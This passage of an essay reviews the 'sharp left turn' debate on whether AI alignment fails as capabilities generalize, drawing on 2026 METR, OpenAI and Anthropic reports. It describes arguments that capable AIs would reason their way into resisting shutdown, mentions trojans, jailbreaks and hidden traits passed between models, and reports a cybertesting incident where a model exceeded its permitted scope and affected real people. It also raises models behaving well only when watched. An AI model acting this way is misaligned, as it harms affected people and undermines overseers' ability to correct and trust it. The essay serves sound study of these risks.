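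Pope's first route is already open. METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of research progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. If a doubling means that AI adds as much progress as people would have made alone, this is roughly where Pope expected the upward bend. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

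A doubled pace doesn't have to lead to a jump. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI does more research work, this work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if the loop is strong enough even with a fixed supply of computing power. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he used to, and he has moved moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates to superintelligence. He still thinks an explosion is far from inevitable, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. He argues that a doubling without hitting that limit would count against the strictest versions of this worry, but that the limit could come later.

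A commenter on Pope's 2023 essay gave an example of such a limit. A person takes a week to design an experiment that has a 50% chance of success, while an AI designs one in an hour with a 75% chance. Each experiment takes three weeks to run. The person averages half a success every 28 days and the AI averages three quarters of a success every 21 days, so the AI is only twice as productive despite thinking far faster. The AI could do better by running many experiments at once, if it had the computing power.

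The 2026 evidence is weakest on generality. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, found that AI agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Kinniment and colleagues tested models on tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America reports that the models remained weaker at these than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at the task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

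These results fit Pope's expectation that AI will advance furthest where someone can check the work. The improvement in designing tests suggests that AI is also getting better at other kinds of work. But developers were training new models throughout, so the improvement doesn't show that a model's judgment improves by itself, as Byrnes expects. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR study, thinks trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

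## Whether alignment would still fall behind

Pope asked why, without the evolution analogy, anyone should expect an AI's alignment to fail just as its abilities become general. People who still expect this have reasons that concern learning in general and don't depend on how humans evolved.

Soares calls good thinking an "attractor well", like a basin that a ball rolls into from wherever it starts. Checking predictions against results and planning several steps ahead help with almost any task, so many different kinds of training push an AI towards these habits. But good thinking can serve different goals, so the AI's goal is a "free parameter". For example, an AI that wants to cure diseases needs the same physics as one that wants to hoard computing power. Soares sees no similarly strong pull towards the goals that developers prefer.

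Soares also thinks that getting better at reasoning will damage an AI's existing alignment. A weak system that has learned to accept shutdown may do so out of habit. A system that reasons well about consequences will recognize that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its other goals, and Soares expects this reasoning to override the habit. A commenter on Pope's essay suggested a similar mechanism, in which training gives an AI many local rules, some of which conflict. Once the AI could reason about how it makes decisions, it would recognize that the conflicts waste effort and rewrite the rules, and the ones its developers cared about might not survive.

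Yudkowsky's version, from *AGI Ruin* (2022), is that "reality hits back" at false beliefs but not at wrong goals. Suppose an AI designs bridges and human engineers rate its designs. If it is wrong about the strength of steel, its bridges will fall down wherever it builds them. If it cares about the ratings and not about the bridges, nothing will correct that goal except the engineers, and they can do so only when they check a design and see that it is bad.

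Byrnes quotes this passage in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and adds an argument about timing. Distribution shifts often come from outside, as when the climate changes and an animal's instincts no longer suit its environment. An AI that makes discoveries causes its own distribution shift, because each discovery gives it new concepts and options. Its motives therefore operate in untested conditions just as its abilities grow, though the AI could still remain aligned in those conditions.

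A commenter on Soares's post questioned whether the two changes would coincide. Reasoning well about science and pursuing goals coherently may have the same underlying structure, but an AI could still learn one long before the other. The commenter imagined someone arguing, before the industrial revolution, that because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making even a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than people can generate. An AI might similarly do superhuman science for years before it had any tendency to resist shutdown. So even if Soares is right about the basin, alignment may not fail "in the same stroke".

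### Many rules fit the same training

Whether an AI's motives hold up in new conditions depends partly on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions among the many that fit its training data. One of Pope's critics, in a comment on his essay, illustrated the problem with a graph of many curves that all pass through the same few points but differ elsewhere. Similarly, many different motives would produce the same good behaviour in training.

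The critic argued that if the data are complicated enough, most of the curves that fit them will be wrong away from the data points. A learner will then probably end up with a bad curve, unless its bias favours the good ones. On this view, it doesn't matter whether evolution or gradient descent does the selecting. The critic would have expected humans to be just as indifferent to their genetic fitness if evolution had selected their behaviour directly rather than through the brain's reward circuitry.

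Pope "very strongly" disagreed. Selecting behaviour directly would mean trying random changes and keeping the best, which crudely approximates gradient descent and is equivalent to it under some simplifying assumptions. He thinks a learner's bias comes mostly from things other than the search method, especially how its parameters map to behaviour. Gradient descent shapes a network's behaviour directly, while genes affect behaviour only through a brain that still has to learn. So Pope doesn't think we can infer from evolution's results which curve a neural network will learn.

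He illustrated the difference with an example in which developers want AIs that do well on a criterion, C. They use a program to search for a reward, F, such that AIs trained on F score well on C. F might reward success at C itself, or only things that correlate with C in the training environment. If it rewards only the correlates, new AIs trained on F in a different environment may earn a lot of reward but do badly on C.

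In the human case, C is genetic fitness and F is the brain's system of rewards, for sweet food and sex among other things. The brain could hardly reward fitness itself, because a person's fitness depends on descendants who may be born long after the actions that led to them. The reward would come too rarely and too late for the person to learn from it. The brain instead rewards steps toward fitness, a technique that machine learning researchers call reward shaping.

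Pope doesn't expect AI developers to have the same trouble. They can put much more into a reward than evolution could, and they could even reward an AI for its estimated genetic fitness. His main reason is that human values came from learning with shaped rewards, so such learning must be able to produce them.

That shows some set of rewards can produce human values in a human brain with a human upbringing, but not that developers have found rewards that will do so in an AI. Developers also rely on stand-ins, such as a rater's approval for a true answer or a passed test for a program that works. But developers can notice when F and C diverge and change F during training, which evolution could not do within anyone's lifetime.

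The critic accepted that evolution and neural networks would generalize differently but thought this was irrelevant. In the critic's view, the argument requires only that neural networks lack a bias towards good motives, and Pope had given no reason to think they have one. The critic said abilities would still generalize, because methods of reasoning that exploit real patterns in the world keep working in new situations. It is fair to ask Pope for evidence of a bias towards good motives, but the critic's own claim needs evidence too. Most of the motives that fit the training data may be bad, but a learner doesn't choose among them at random, and nobody in the exchange showed which ones gradient descent prefers.

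### Eight techniques and eleven advances

Pope did offer some evidence from AI development. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and he expected no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. One of the techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people would rate highly. Pope expected RLHF to carry over well when developers switched from OpenAI's original scaling laws to the later "Chinchilla" ones, which changed how developers divided computing power between model size and training data.

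He expected somewhat more trouble from RETRO, a design in which the model looks up passages of text as it works. Developers would have to retune their RLHF settings and keep track of an extra component, but he thought ordinary engineering could handle this. He made one major exception for interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, because different designs may need different methods. He also pointed out that the researchers behind these advances had not tried to keep alignment techniques working, so some effort to do so should reduce the interference further.

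These were predictions, and Pope had not tested all 88 pairs. He urged others to start by picking one technique and one advance at random and measuring whether the advance made the technique less effective.

A commenter objected that he had listed the wrong kind of advance. Chinchilla and RETRO change how developers build a model, while the sharp left turn is about what a model can do. A better test would be whether RLHF still works on a model that has just learned to translate accurately between English and French. The commenter thought alignment techniques had passed such tests so far. The worry was about a much larger set of abilities that would all arrive at nearly the same point in training.

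Pope later said that critics had read this part of his essay too broadly. He was asking only whether AI research done by AIs would break alignment. If AIs make the same sorts of advances as human researchers, but faster, then past human advances are a sensible guide. The argument is reasonable within those limits, but it leaves open what happens when one model becomes far more capable than any before it.

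The history of RLHF gives Pope some further support. Someone who joined his later debate with Mowshowitz said nearly all the evidence showed that more capable models are easier to work with and that the old techniques usually work better on them. Another participant replied that this would stop being true if a model were deceiving its developers. Even without deception, a more capable model can get better at exploiting flaws in its reward, so the same training can give worse results.

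Pope was more worried about AIs that refine their own training data, because he thinks models get their values mainly from data. He still considered the risk manageable. He argued that training a model to act a certain way in one situation mostly makes it act the same way in similar situations. He added that models already learn from a huge variety of internet text, and that today's techniques wouldn't work at all if any given part of it were likely to ruin their alignment.

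A commenter answered with two counterexamples, trojans and jailbreaks. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone can plant with a small amount of training data, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks are especially relevant because the model keeps its abilities on an input where its alignment has failed, which is a small version of what Soares predicts. However, people search hard for these inputs, and the model gains no ability when its alignment fails.

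Pope conceded that the longer-term effects of training new models on the outputs of old ones were harder to predict. Later research has given him more reason for caution. Zershaaneh Qureshi, describing work by the AI researcher Owain Evans, warns that if the older model is misaligned, deleting its visibly bad outputs may not remove the unwanted traits, which could survive in subtler patterns and stay hidden until something triggers them.

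### Knowing what you want

Beren Millidge argued the opposite of Soares's claim in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). As Byrnes summarizes the argument, people usually find it much easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for instance, doesn't know how to make a "super-plague", but he firmly opposes making one. So if developers can give an AI human preferences, they can include preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do, and these will still apply when the AI learns how. An AI that is unsure can ask or act cautiously.

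This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI could not know what people would want in a new situation, but Soares expects capable AIs to understand human wishes perfectly well and to want something else. Millidge's argument starts from an AI that already has the right preferences, and Byrnes asks how firmly it has them. It might obey in every situation it has met and stop obeying as its ideas and options change.

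A commenter on Byrnes's review suggested a reason the preferences might be firmer than they are in people. Evolution gave humans crude rewards that respond to what they taste and feel. Language models learn from court cases, philosophy books and millions of personal stories, so they could tie their goals to concepts, which are meant to carry over to new situations. If so, judging by humans would make alignment look harder than it is. But a model can understand very well what people want without making that its goal.

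### A designer who leaves

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for anyone to draw detailed lessons from it. He instead tells a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev is intelligent but not all-knowing, and she wants each person to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, makes some adjustments, then leaves the humans alone until she returns in 2025.

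She finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others take Ozempic because they don't like the hunger drive she gave them. She gave people drives for novelty and beauty so that they would explore their surroundings, but those drives now lead some of them to stay indoors and play video games. Hardly anyone wants genetic fitness for its own sake. If people did, Byrnes remarks, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

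Some writers think Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans have not died out and most still want children. Byrnes replies that there is no answer to whether she should be pleased, because Ev is fictional and he could give her any number of goals that would have led to the same design. He cares instead that humans surprised her, and that a future AI might surprise its programmers too.

Ev can think ahead, unlike natural selection, so nobody can blame the result on a lack of foresight. But the surprises in the story are still facts about human history, and the drives that led to them came from natural selection. One of Pope's objections also still applies, because the people Ev meets in 2025 learned their tastes from scratch in the modern world, while Byrnes is worried about a single AI whose goals change as it keeps learning. So the story makes Byrnes's worry easy to understand but doesn't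 add much evidence for it.

It is also very unrealistic in one respect, as Byrnes himself points out. Ev went away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their AIs. Pope's critic had argued that watching might not be enough, because an AI might learn too fast for corrections to arrive in time, or might behave during training in ways that stop corrections from working. Pope answered that developers, unlike evolution, can check on an AI and intervene as often as they like. That addresses the speed of learning, but not the possibility that an AI resists correction.

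Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement comes from how much supervision people assume. People who work with today's chatbots picture a human who reviews each new idea and can give feedback on it, and under those conditions he finds Millidge's optimism reasonable. He doesn't expect those conditions to last, because he thinks someone will build AIs that generate, judge and accumulate ideas without people. He argues that tests before release can't settle how such an AI will turn out, just as knowing someone well today doesn't tell you what they will value in thirty years.

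Perhaps an AI like this would use its creativity only on the problem it was given, such as designing a protein, and never on finding strange new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes considers this neither likely by default nor hopeless, and says he would need to know more about how the AI worked. Overall, he leans pessimistic. He says one way around the problem is to give AIs human-like social and moral drives and then accept whatever they come to want, much as each generation does with its children.

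### What recent models can tell us

Soares said in 2022 that he would not be reassured by language models that answer moral questions just as well as they answer other questions. Chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, he wrote, but that doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger drive for genetic fitness. Bad results are more informative than good ones, and they are more of a problem for Pope, who expects alignment to carry over fairly well.

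OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a direct test that compared two versions of a model. In the middle of training, one version learned from documents meant to make it better aligned, and the other learned from misaligned documents. The two behaved differently on tests that resembled the documents, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar, and they scored about the same on realistic chats and tasks. This counts against the simple hope that good values, once taught, will carry over to every situation. But OpenAI presents it as an early result for one model and thinks other varieties of the method might do better. The model also didn't become more capable between the tests, so the results are little evidence of how a sudden gain in ability would affect alignment.

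Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a more serious failure, which occurred during a test of hacking skill. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its publicly released models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

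So a highly capable model can pursue its task past the limits its testers had in mind, and can do so more often than once in a thousand tries. We can't tell from the count alone whether the model disregarded those limits or misunderstood them, and Soares's prediction is about an AI that understands them perfectly well. We also can't tell whether less capable models would have stayed within the limits, which we would need to know to connect the failure with a gain in ability.

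Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present across situations and that nobody has noticed. It bases this partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. That is sensible if alignment changes gradually from one model to the next, but earlier models would be a poor guide in a sharp left turn. The report's limitations include the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

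METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no experiments on the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

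A review of this kind can check Anthropic's reasoning, but it can't supply new evidence about the models. In its list of limitations, Anthropic also warns that the models might have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe" and might recognize tests more often than it thinks. A model that behaves well only because it knows it is being watched would get the same reassuring results as an aligned one.
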